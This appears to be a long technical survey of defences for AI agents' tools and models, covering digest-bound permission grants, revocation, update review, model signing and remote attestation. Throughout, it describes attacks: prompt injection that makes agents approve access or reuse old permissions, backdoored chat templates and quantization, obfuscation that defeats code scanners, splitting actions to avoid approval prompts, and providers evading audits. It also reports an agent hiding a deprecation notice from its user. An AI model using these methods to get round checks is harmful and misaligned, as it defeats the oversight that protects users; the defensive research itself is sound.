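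Das's check happens immediately before the tool runs. It compares a digest of the actual arguments with the digest recorded when the permission was issued, so nobody can turn a permitted $12 refund into a $1,200 one. Each permission works once, and the one in the draft's example expires after nine seconds. However, the draft identifies a tool by its name, function, address and protocol, and has no field for a digest of its code, so new code at the same address could receive the same permission. Schrock's grant also lacks this field, and both would need it to detect a replaced tool.

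Forbidding certain shell commands is a weak way to close the other routes. Rashidi's survey includes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. A language model proposed ways around the lists, and a sandbox ran the proposals. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass.

It is more reliable to make the shell useless for getting around the check. If only the verified calendar process receives the calendar login, a `curl` command cannot delete events, and a changed tool that the agent starts from the shell has no more access than the shell had. Limiting the shell's network access helps for the same reason, though it can interfere with ordinary work such as installing packages.

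### Revocation and lingering authority

Even when the code stays the same, a temporary permission can remain usable after the part of the task that justified it has ended. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the title phrase for such a permission and describes PORTICO, a gate that ties each temporary permission to a grant period.

In one example, a coding agent has to add a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it over to `src/serialization.py`:

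1. The agent starts with access to the API file, its test file and the command that runs the test.
2. It requests access to the serialization file. A task contract, written in advance, allows this, so PORTICO opens a grant and issues handles for reading and writing the file. A handle is a reference that works only during that grant period.
3. The agent edits the file through the handles.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO closes the grant.
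5. If the agent tries to use an old handle, PORTICO refuses, even though the file's name is still in the model's context.

PORTICO runs the tests itself and ignores the model's claims that the work is finished. Otherwise, a manipulated model could control when its own permissions end.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never closed them. Both completed the task in all 10 runs. Afterward, the agent could read the file again in all 10 runs when grants stayed open, and in none with PORTICO. In another test, the model received a planted instruction to reuse an old handle to change a file, alter a Git repository or send data over the network. The unauthorized action took place in all six cases when grants stayed open, and in none with PORTICO.

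These results follow almost directly from the design. They confirm that the mechanism works but don't measure how often agents misuse old permissions in practice. The task completion figures are more informative: in 42 further runs on real software projects, the agents completed 31 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 when grants stayed open. Santos-Grueiro attributes the difference to grants that closed too early, contracts with no way to reopen them, and models that didn't request a new grant.

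PORTICO assumes that the tools are trustworthy and doesn't check their code. A digest-bound gate could add this check by closing the grant when a digest changes. Every handle issued under the grant would then stop working immediately, including any the agent had not yet used.

If the user revokes a grant after the gate has approved a call but before the tool acts, the call may still go ahead. PORTICO's test version avoids this by handling one request at a time. A gate that handles several at once has to check the handle again immediately before the action. Schrock's design requires the same late check and refuses the action if it cannot determine from the database whether the grant is still valid. Revoking a grant after an action has begun can only prevent later actions.

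An agent may also have passed part of its permission to another agent. Schrock requires every grant to specify "direct" revocation, which leaves the passed-on permissions valid, or "cascade" revocation, which ends them too. Cascade is the better choice when a grant is revoked because the tool's code has changed, since the new code is no safer when a different agent runs it.

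## Updates and re-approval after a legitimate change

A gate that revokes a grant whenever a digest changes will block security fixes as well as attacks. The digest check is therefore only as useful as the approver's judgment of each new release, and approvals can be needed often. In Hossen's repositories, a standing approval would have needed renewal at about one commit in ten.

### From refusal to a new grant

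Suppose the publisher of the calendar tool releases version 1.5. It fixes a flaw in the way the tool reads invitations, but it also adds a function that emails reminders. The update could go like this:

1. The installer puts version 1.5 in a new directory and leaves the approved copy of version 1.4 alone. No grant contains the new digest, so the gate refuses to run version 1.5.
2. The gate compares the two versions and lists every changed file, dependency and tool description, along with any new permissions that version 1.5 requests.
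3. A reviewer reads the comparison and decides whether the changes make sense for this tool.
4. If the reviewer approves, the issuer signs a new grant that contains the new digest.
5. The gate revokes the old grant, stops any process still running version 1.4, and starts version 1.5.

The reviewer can accept the new code without accepting the new permissions. Here, the reviewer wants the fix but not the reminders (the digests are again illustrative):

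| Field | Old grant | Requested for version 1.5 | New grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest | `9f2c41d7...e06b` | `4ad97c10...813f` | `4ad97c10...813f` |
| Operations | `read_events` | `read_events`, `send_reminder` | `read_events` |
| Hosts | `api.calendar.example` | `api.calendar.example`, `mail.example` | `api.calendar.example` |

The code for sending reminders is still in the tool, but it can't reach the mail server as long as the operating system enforces the limit on hosts.

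The comparison has to come from the files themselves, because the publisher writes the release notes and may leave out important changes, as Cursor did when it fixed its approval flaw. It should also cover dependencies.

Revoking the old grant prevents an attacker from bringing back version 1.4 with its known flaw. In case version 1.5 does not work, the gate can keep the old files for a while without a grant, so that going back requires a new approval but not a new download.

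### Who may approve the new version

For a personal tool, the natural reviewer is the user whose data the tool can reach. A company can have its security team approve each digest once for everybody, which avoids many separate reviews and leaves the decision to people who can read code, but a mistake by that team then affects the whole company. In a shared repository, people should not approve their own changes, since the attacker in the Cursor example had permission to commit.

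The agent that wants to use the tool should not approve it either. Its context may contain an attacker's text, which can lead it to approve things. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested this on browser agents, using planted page text and a consent page for access that the task had never mentioned. Without a defense, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the access in all 30 runs, which covered three versions of the consent page, including one with an instruction to review the request first. On similar pages, GPT-5.4 approved in 4 of 10 runs. A gate with declared limits on access stopped all 30 further attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 and still let the authorized approvals through.

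These small tests covered account access, not tool updates, and other models may better resist an attacker's instructions. But a reviewer that follows them even some of the time is a poor safeguard. An agent can still help by explaining what changed, if whoever reviews the update also sees the actual comparison and signing the grant requires a key the agent cannot use.

### Accepting files that look similar

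To save work, the gate could skip the review when the new file closely resembles the old one. SHA-256 cannot measure resemblance, so Kan and colleagues used TLSH, a hash function that gives similar digests to similar files. The distance between two TLSH digests is small when the files are alike, so the gate can accept an update if

distance(old file, new file) < *t*,

where *t* is a threshold that somebody chooses in advance.

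The researchers tested this on 40 legitimate updates to a small tool and three malicious ones from the ETUDE attack. Of the legitimate updates, 20 were small edits and 20 added functions such as caching or text statistics.

| Update | Distance from the approved file |
|---|---|
| All 40 legitimate updates | 1 to 221 |
| The 20 legitimate updates that add functions | 173 to 221 |
| Malicious: places an order | 145 |
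| Malicious: sends credentials to an outsider | 156 |
| Malicious: overwrites a research note | 233 |

A threshold of 145 blocks all three malicious updates, but also 22 of the 40 legitimate ones. A threshold of 233 admits all 40 legitimate updates but blocks only the malicious update that overwrites the note. No value in between blocks every malicious update and admits every legitimate one, because two of the malicious updates are closer to the approved file than any update that adds a function.

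The original file was only 808 bytes long, so the harmful code made up a large part of each malicious version. Harmful code is easier to hide in a larger file. When Kan and colleagues added some to a file from GitHub's official MCP server, the distance between the original and the altered file was only 3. Between two real releases of that server, 16 of the 17 changed files had distances from 1 to 14, so a threshold strict enough to catch the harmful version would also have blocked genuine changes. One legitimate update to an MCP server from Amazon's cloud business was at least as far from its predecessor as the most distant malicious update, so any threshold that allowed it would have allowed all three attacks.

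The set of examples is small, and the researchers wrote the malicious updates themselves. But the method would probably fail on a larger set too, because the amount of changed code has little to do with the harm it can cause. In the earlier calendar example, changing one letter in an address was enough to send the user's login to an attacker.

### Automated code review

Another way to save work is to have a program read the new code. Kan and colleagues had Cisco's MCP Scanner, using the language model GLM-5.3-Flash, check every update, and they let the new version run only if the scanner clearly approved it. When the code was readable, the scanner rejected 98.3% of the malicious updates, and none of them ran.

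The researchers then processed the tools with PyArmor, a program that makes Python code unreadable without changing what it does. The scanner now rejected only 6.7% of the malicious updates, and the attack succeeded in 85.0% of 1,200 tasks. Publishers also use PyArmor to protect their intellectual property, so unreadable code is not in itself a sign of an attack. Of the harmless examples, the scanner approved all 100 readable ones but rejected 7 of the 100 unreadable ones and gave no clear result for 2.

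A scanner also needs the whole file. In a separate test, the same scanner received only 2,000 characters of each readable malicious tool, which left out the harmful part, and it found nothing wrong in any of 15 reviews. With the full source, it raised an objection in 14 of 15. A large update may not fit into one request to a model, so the gate should not accept a partial review.

Kan and colleagues also tried two scanners made for skills, SkillFortify and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, on the same three malicious updates and on 20 legitimate ones.

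| Scanner | Readable malicious | Readable legitimate | Unreadable malicious | Unreadable legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillFortify | Rejected all 3 | Rejected all 20 | Accepted all 3 | Accepted all 20 |
| SkillSpector | Accepted all 3 | Accepted all 20 | Rejected all 3 | Rejected all 20 |

Both scanners' verdicts depended entirely on whether the code was readable, so neither distinguished attacks from maintenance. SkillSpector ran without its language-model stage, which might have done better on the readable code.

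Refusing unreadable updates still makes sense, since nobody can properly review them, but users lose tools whose publishers protect their code. A milder rule would refuse an unreadable update only if the approved version was readable. That rule would have missed the attacks in this experiment, where the approved version was unreadable too.

Anyone who combines several scanners must decide what to do when they disagree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) examines the results of three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the skill registry of the agent project OpenClaw. VirusTotal checks files with about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services, a second scanner searches for dangerous patterns in code and text, and SkillSpector assesses a skill's instructions and the access it requests.

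At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, but 81.9% of these were flagged by only one. All three scanners flagged 468. A gate would therefore refuse 52.8% of the registry if it blocked a skill after any warning, and 0.69% if it required warnings from all three.

The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. Of the 206 skills that the registry judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. No scanner had raised a warning for 24.3%. These figures do not show which scanner is more accurate, because the registry's verdicts come from an automated review that takes the scanners' results into account. Several of the researchers work for NVIDIA.

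SkillSpector flagged 32.7% of the skills that the registry had classified as clean. Many of these warnings concern access that a skill legitimately needs. For an update, it is therefore more useful to run the same scanner on both versions and look for new warnings. The calendar tool would trigger a warning about private data in version 1.4 as well, but a warning about a newly added download would need an explanation.

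*Stars Don't Save You*, an analysis of 9,695 MCP servers by the security company TrendAI, found that popularity, activity and verification badges do not reliably indicate security.

### Approval fatigue

If the scanners cannot decide, a person has to, and people who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them. The best evidence on coding agents comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. Users approve 97% of the program's permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

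An automated classifier, the "auto mode" of the title, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because none of their own files were at risk. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that an automated check can spot dangerous commands better than a tired user can. This does not show that such a classifier can replace the review of updates, because it judges an agent's calls, not the code behind them.

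Experience with security problems does not seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, not significantly lower than the 67% among the others. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, the share was 70%, compared with 43% among those who did not. People who use agents heavily may both hear of more problems and approve more, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

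The content of the prompt may matter more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 problem reports it analyzed, 80 involved users who had switched to automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that contained too little information. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old and new code) were less likely to approve without scrutiny four sensitive types of action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they want a different one, but they evidently read plans before answering.

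A request to approve an update should therefore be rare and show what changed. For example, it should list that version 1.5 of the calendar tool changes two files, adds one network host and brings in no new packages, and it should link to the diff. A prompt that reads only "The calendar tool has changed. Allow?" gives the user no basis for a decision.

The gate should also not infer from past approvals that later updates to a tool are acceptable. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A publisher could also exploit a gate that made this inference by sending a series of harmless updates before a harmful one.

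### The cost of never updating

Someone tired of reviews could keep the approved version forever. The digest would always match, but the tool would never receive a security fix, as with the servers that Corelight froze.

Some MCP servers will not receive fixes because their maintainers have abandoned them. The security company Glow examined coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested such a server. According to Help Net Security, the agent appears to have taken the package's name from the model's training data in 98% of these sessions, and the user had asked for the package in the other 2%. In one case the agent chose an old example server from Anthropic over the one GitHub maintains, although the Anthropic server's repository carries a notice that it will get no more security updates.

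Glow found four serious flaws in these old servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. Hidden instructions in content the agent reads can make the agent use this server to start any program on the user's machine. The maintainers archived the server in May 2025 and do not plan to fix it.

The abandoned packages have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025. This count includes repeated and automated downloads, so the number of users is much smaller. Glow looked only at sessions that involved an abandoned server, so its figures do not measure how often agents choose one. Nobody has yet reported an attack that uses the flaws.

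A digest check gives no protection here, because the flaw is part of the approved code. It does help if somebody takes over an abandoned server. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) describes how an attacker can register a GitHub account name that a developer has given up and publish a different server at the old address. The gate would block the replacement for anyone who had approved the original, but new users would have no earlier digest to compare it with.

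Agents do not reliably notice that a package is out of date. In one of Glow's sessions, the agent looked up a package, got the reply "This package is deprecated", installed it anyway and did not tell the user. The gate should look up this status itself and show it to the person who approves the tool. Removing deprecated packages from npm would be simpler, but npm lets an owner do this only if, among other conditions, the package had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and the old GitHub server had 185,239.

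### Waiting periods, automatic approval and expiry dates

Several measures can reduce the number of reviews or the risk while a review is pending.

A waiting period gives other people time to find an attack before the gate accepts a release. The gate blocks any release younger than, for example, seven days. Some package managers, including pnpm for JavaScript, have a setting for this. One day would have been enough for the two PyPI packages in the skills.sh campaign, but even seven days would have been too short for the malicious skills, which stayed up for about three weeks. Waiting also delays security fixes, while the published fix may show attackers where the flaw is. An exception for urgent fixes should depend on an independent vulnerability database, since an attacker can call any release an urgent fix.

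The gate could also automatically approve any update that requests no new permissions. This rule would avoid many reviews, but it would have admitted every ETUDE update, because the harmful code used only access that the tool already had. The rule is reasonable for a tool that could do little damage even if it were malicious, such as a text formatter without access to files or the network. It is too weak for the calendar tool, which could delete every event.

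Sandboxes make this kind of automatic approval safer. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatically approving sandboxed actions reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The paper adds that this works only if somebody has configured the sandbox correctly.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) shows how an attacker can avoid triggering an approval prompt by keeping each action below the threshold for one. In its tests, an attack that split one payment into several small ones always succeeded when the policy had no limit on the total, and never succeeded when it did. In a simulation of users who become more likely to approve with every prompt, reducing the number of prompts helped only if the system still required approval for the actions that mattered. This result depends on assumptions about how quickly people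 tire, but it supports using permissions to decide which updates a person must see: those that request more access and those to tools that already have a lot of it.

While a review is pending, the new version can run with a reduced grant. Version 1.5 of the calendar tool might get a copy of the calendar and no network access. The user can then test the fix early, although many tools do nothing useful without a network. Good behavior during the trial is weak evidence of safety, since malicious code can delay its attack, as SANDWORM_MODE did for two to four days. Reducing the old version's grant may be more useful. If version 1.4 has a flaw in how it reads invitations, the gate can block that operation and let the tool keep listing events.

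An expiry date on the old digest helps catch abandoned tools, because somebody has to review the tool again even if its code never changes. At renewal, the gate should show whether a newer version exists, whether the current one has known flaws and whether the publisher still maintains it. Otherwise the renewal becomes another prompt that people click through. Frequent expiry causes fatigue, but a distant date leaves a flawed tool in use for longer, so the period can depend on the risk, perhaps a month for a tool that opens unknown web pages and a year for one that formats text. A warning two weeks ahead gives the reviewer time to act before an unattended job stops.

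## Model files, hosted models and remote tools

A grant can also specify which model an agent may use. The model chooses the tool calls, so replacing it can change what the agent does even if every tool stays the same. If the model's files are on the user's machine, the gate can hash them just as it hashes a tool's code. If a provider runs the model or the tool on its own servers, the gate has no files to hash and must rely on other evidence.

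### The parts of a local model

Most of a language model's size is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. But a program needs several other parts to run the model, and the grant has to cover all of them.

| Part | What it does | What an attacker could do by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Contain the numbers learned in training | Change any of the model's behavior, and in the older pickle format also run code when the file loads |
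| Configuration | Sets the model's structure and default settings | Make the program load different code or pick words more randomly |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into numbered pieces for the model | Swap two words' numbers, so that the model receives a different text |
| Prompt template | Combines instructions, messages and tool descriptions into one text | Insert hidden instructions |
| Adapters | Add small sets of weights for a particular task | Change the model's behavior without changing the main weight files |
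| Loader code | Builds the model in memory | Run any program with the user's privileges |

Many prompt templates are small programs that run before every reply, but they are easy to overlook because they look like formatting. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to such templates to insert hidden instructions whenever the user's message contained a chosen phrase. The phrase cut the models' factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, and they performed as well as before when it was absent. The attack worked on eighteen models, and the altered files passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Because the attack didn't change the weights, a digest of the weights alone would not have detected it.

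GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, packs the weights, tokenizer and template into one file, so a digest of the file covers all three. The gate must also ensure that the program running the model uses the template in the file, because some programs, such as llama.cpp, let users supply a different one at startup. Reviewing templates is more manageable than the number of files suggests. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files, but Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates among them. A reviewer can often compare a template with the one the model's developer published.

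Loader code is less common. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. Hugging Face's Transformers library lets a model's configuration refer to code in another repository. That code's version is set separately, so the code can still change if the user fixes only the model's version. Adapters cause a similar problem because an adapter's configuration usually identifies the main model by name, so the grant should contain digests of both the adapter and the main model.

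### Model names that change hands

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author and its name, as in `DentalAI/toothfAIry`. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) uses this fictional model, which finds cavities in dental images, to show how a name can start to refer to a different model. If DentalAI deletes its account, anyone can register the account name again and upload a harmful model at the old address. Programs that download the model by name will then load the new one.

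In that case users may get a warning, because downloads fail until somebody takes over the name. They get no warning if DentalAI first transfers its models to another company, because Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old address to the new one and downloads keep working. If an attacker then registers the old name, the redirect stops and users receive the attacker's model.

Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found abandoned names in the model catalogs of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They registered a name from each catalog, uploaded a model that opened a connection back to them, and deployed it. Both times they gained access to the environment that ran the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names open to takeover. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans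 daily for models whose authors no longer exist and blocks their deployment.

A branch name doesn't solve the problem, because whoever controls the repository can point the branch at new files. Saraf and Balassiano recommend fixing the download to a specific commit. A new owner cannot put different files behind an old commit identifier without breaking the hash function, so the download fails unless the new owner has uploaded the original files. Because these identifiers normally use SHA-1, the gate should still compute its own SHA-256 digests of the files it receives. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano suggest keeping a private copy of the model, which also protects against the original disappearing.

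### Quantized and converted models

Many people run a modified version of a model, such as a quantized one. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so the model fits into less memory. According to Fogel and colleagues, developers typically release the full-precision weights and leave it largely to the community to make the quantized files.

Quantizing a model rewrites its weight files and changes their digests, so the gate will refuse the quantized model even if nobody tampered with it. The new digests can't show whether the person who quantized the model also added a backdoor. Converting the files to another format causes the same problem, even if every weight stays the same.

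Users could download the approved original and quantize it themselves. If the conversion program always produces the same output from the same input, other people can repeat the conversion to confirm that a published file comes from that original. But the converted model can be harmful even if nobody tampered with the conversion. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained models that seemed harmless at full precision and became harmful after an ordinary GGUF conversion.

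The attack relies on quantization rounding the weights, which lets an attacker make some changes to the original model without losing the harmful behavior of the quantized version. Egashira and colleagues tested this on three models and nine types of quantization. They report a difference of 88.7 percentage points for insecure code and 85.0 points for inserting content of the attacker's choice.

A reviewer who tested only the original would have missed this. The tests should use the file that will run, and the grant should contain that file's digest.

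### Signed models

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), released in June 2025 by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, is a standard way to sign all of a model's files together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that a separate signature file lists the model's files with a digest of each, and one signature covers the whole list. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that it trusts the signer and compares the files with the list.

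The publisher can sign with its own key, a company certificate or Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates. The verifier should also reject any file that isn't on the list, because the program that loads the model might use it.

A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the publisher signed. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds that a signature does not guarantee the model's performance, fairness or robustness. Anyone who fine-tunes or quantizes the model has to sign the result again. A grant tied only to the signer would also cover the publisher's later versions, so the grant should contain a digest of the whole signed list, which CoSAI calls a root hash.

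CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights occupies 140 gigabytes, so a computer that hashes one gigabyte per second needs over two minutes for each check. Hashing several files at once is faster. The gate can also check the model once, when it loads it, and then send every request to that running copy.

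NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF also lists Google's Kaggle as having integrated OMS, but describes that implementation as a prototype. In 2026, Fogel and colleagues found that the templates and other auxiliary files in open models still largely lacked guarantees of origin.

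Users of a signed model may not verify it. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company's software for running models automatically checks downloads for changed files, but verifying the signature is a separate step.

### What a gate can bind for a remote service

Model signing helps only users who have the files. For closed-source tools, Zhou hashes only the name, version and interface, so the publisher can change the code without invalidating the agent's certificate. Zhou acknowledges this limit, which also applies to any MCP server running on its publisher's infrastructure.

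A gate can still tie the permission to four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint identity: the domain name and the key that secures the connection | An impostor's server | Any change by the real operator |
| Tool definition: a digest of the description and schemas | New instructions to the model or new arguments | New code behind the same definition |
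| Dated model version, such as `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | A response that reports a different version | A substitution that the provider hides |
| Provider attestation: a signed statement with a digest of the running software | A change that the provider reports | A false statement, unless secure hardware produces the digest |

For the endpoint, the gate can require a valid certificate for the approved domain name, or store the public key if the provider keeps the same key. It should not store a digest of the whole certificate, because websites renew their certificates regularly and each renewal changes the digest.

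A dated model version is better than a general name such as `gpt-4.1`, which the provider can point to a newer version. But the date is only a label, and the provider still decides which model runs.

### Detecting a substituted model

Providers can save money by running a smaller or quantized model instead of the one they advertise. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to detect this substitution from the responses.

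Asking a model to identify itself does not work well. Models could usually give their family name and developer but not their size or whether they were quantized, and a provider can add a hidden instruction telling the model to give a false name. In earlier research, programs that recognize a model's writing style distinguished different models about 98% of the time. But Cai and colleagues found that these programs were right only about half the time when comparing a model with its quantized version, which is no better than guessing.

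A provider can also substitute only some of the responses. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that nobody can detect this from a single response. Comparing many responses is also difficult, because honest providers use different settings, such as how randomly the model picks words.

*API-TAIL* measures how surprising each response would be if it came from the advertised model. Legitimate changes in settings shift the scores of all responses together, while a substitute model produces individual responses that remain unusual across settings. The auditor needs the advertised model's word probabilities to calculate the scores, so the method is most useful for models whose weights are public.

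### Hardware attestation

Some processors can provide stronger evidence of what a remote server is running. They load the software into a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory that the server's other software cannot read or change. Intel's TDX and the confidential-computing mode of NVIDIA's H100 are examples. Before the agent sends any private data, its gate can check the server in five steps:

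1. **Measurement.** While the server loads the software, the hardware hashes it and stores the digest where the software cannot overwrite it.
2. **Challenge.** The gate sends a random number. The software inside the TEE creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one there.
3. **Signed report.** The hardware signs a report that contains the digest, the random number and a fingerprint of the public key.
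4. **Comparison.** The gate verifies the signature with the manufacturer's certificate, checks that the random number is its own, and compares the digest with the expected one.
5. **Key release.** If everything matches, the gate encrypts a data key with the public key and sends it to the server. Only the measured software can decrypt it.

If the operator loads different software, the digest changes and the gate does not release the data key. The operator could forward a genuine report from another machine, but the private key would be on the other machine, so the substitute software couldn't decrypt anything. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report.

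The first measurement often covers only the software that starts the system. A model's weights usually load later, so the measured software has to hash them and stop if the digest doesn't match the expected one. When a GPU does the calculations, the gate needs a report from the GPU too.

The user must still trust the manufacturer to design the hardware correctly and protect its signing keys, and trust whoever supplied the expected digest to have examined the right software. If the provider publishes its source code and anyone can build software with the same digest from it, outsiders can examine the software themselves. The user must also trust the operator, who has physical access to the machine. Researchers have extracted signing keys from such systems by attaching equipment to the server's memory.

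Zhou notes that most hosted model services do not offer this kind of attestation. A cryptographic proof can instead show that a particular model produced an output, without special hardware. But one such system takes about 120 seconds to create a proof for a model with 7 billion weights, which is too slow for most tool calls.

### Replay checks

A cheaper test is to replay some of the requests. The verifier runs the advertised model again on a recorded request, with the same settings, and compares the two outputs. Zhou does this character by character:

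CharMatch = (number of positions with the same character) ÷ (length of the longer output)

The check passes if the result is at least a threshold *θ*. The measure is strict because one extra letter near the beginning shifts every later character.

To test how repeatable outputs are, Zhou sent prompts to nine models from seven providers. The temperature, which controls randomness, was set to zero, so each model should always have chosen the most likely next word. Outputs can still vary because servers process requests in groups, and the grouping can affect how calculations are rounded. If the rounding changes one word, the text after it changes too.

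Over 15,120 comparisons, CharMatch averaged 0.538 for two outputs of the same model and 0.114 for outputs of different models. The same-model average varied 5.8-fold.

| Model | Average match with itself |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
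| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

A single check works well for Claude Haiku 4.5 but poorly for models near the bottom of the table. At the best overall threshold, 0.146, outputs of the same model passed only 57 percentage points more often than outputs of different models. The sample size is also unclear. Zhou describes 100 prompts with ten repetitions for each model, which would require 9,000 calls, but reports 5,400.

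In another experiment, Zhou added backdoors to three open models through additional training. Replay checks detected the altered models in at least 90% of trials in each of 357 test configurations. They were easy to detect because the training had also changed their answers to ordinary prompts, and the average match with the original was only 0.057. Zhou leaves open whether an attacker could build a backdoor that changes those answers less.

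### How much a series of passed checks shows

Suppose a verifier replays *n* requests and every check passes. The model may still fail on requests that nobody checked. Let *p* be the probability that a randomly chosen request would fail. If the requests are independent, the probability that all *n* pass is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

This probability is very small if *p* is large. The verifier chooses a small number *α*, such as 0.05, and rules out every *p* for which a perfect result would have a probability below *α*. The remaining values satisfy

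(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≥ *α*, and therefore *p* ≤ 1 − *α*^(1/*n*).

Zhou uses *ε* for the share of requests on which the model could still fail and writes the result as

*ε* ≤ 1 − *α*^(1/*n*).

With *α* = 0.05, which corresponds to 95% confidence, the bound has these values:

| Checks, all passed | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

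For larger numbers of checks, the bound is close to 3/*n*, so halving it takes about twice as many checks. The bound also doesn't rule out occasional substitution. If 2% of a provider's responses would fail a check, the provider has a 13% chance of passing 100 checks in a row. An agent that makes 10,000 requests a day would receive about 200 such responses daily.

### What the bound assumes

Above all, the provider must not be able to recognize a check. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could compare incoming requests with known test questions, send the matches to the advertised model, and send everything else to a cheaper one. The provider would pass every check even if it used the cheaper model for all ordinary requests.

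The verifier can avoid this by choosing some of the agent's requests at random after the responses arrive, then replaying them. The replay has to run on a copy of the model that the provider does not control, because otherwise the provider can use the same substitute both times and the outputs may match. For a closed model, there may be no independent copy, so a replay can show only that the service gives consistent answers.

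The checked requests must also resemble the ones that matter later. A model with a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase could pass hundreds of ordinary checks, and an attacker could then trigger the backdoor with that phrase. The bound does not apply to a model that the provider installs after the last check.

The limit on the share of substituted responses also assumes that a substitute's responses always fail the check. If a substitute passes by chance with probability *q*, the limit rises to *ε*/(1 − *q*). With *q* = 0.5, 100 passed checks rule out only shares above 5.9%. Zhou estimates *q* at about 0.02. However, the proposed threshold for prose is 0.10, which is below the average match of 0.114 between different models, so chance passes may be much more common for prose.

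A higher threshold would reduce chance passes but cause more false alarms. A genuine model that fails 5% of checks will pass 20 in a row just 36% of the time. The verifier can allow a few failures, but this weakens the bound.

Replay is much less useful for remote tools than for models. A calendar may change between two calls, and repeating a payment could charge the user twice. Even if the outputs match, the tool may have taken a hidden action like those in the ETUDE experiment.

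### Authorizing resources that a provider returns

Some calls to remote services give the agent something it can use later, such as a rented server, an account or a login. The gate can check the call in advance, but not exactly what the provider will return.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a task that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated server with read-only access. The order, price and delivery are all correct, but the server comes with an administrator's login and access to outside networks. This can happen without any change to the tool or its definition.

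Their design therefore requires a second decision after delivery:

1. The gate approves the proposed purchase, reserves the money and sends the order.
2. When the server arrives, the gate puts it in quarantine, where the agent cannot use it.
3. The gate gets the server's actual permissions from the provider's authenticated records.
4. If those permissions fit the task's limits, the agent receives a handle for using the server through the gate. The agent never receives the login itself.

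The gate rechecks the permissions at each later use. If the provider's records are missing or unclear, the server stays in quarantine. Some cloud services already separate part of this decision. Amazon's, for example, requires one permission to start a server and another to give it a particular role.

A spending limit cannot replace the second decision, because an agent could use several names to obtain four free servers when the task allows only one. A refund could also restore the money while the login still works. Zhu and Wang therefore limit the number of active resources separately from the budget and count different names for the same owner as one owner.

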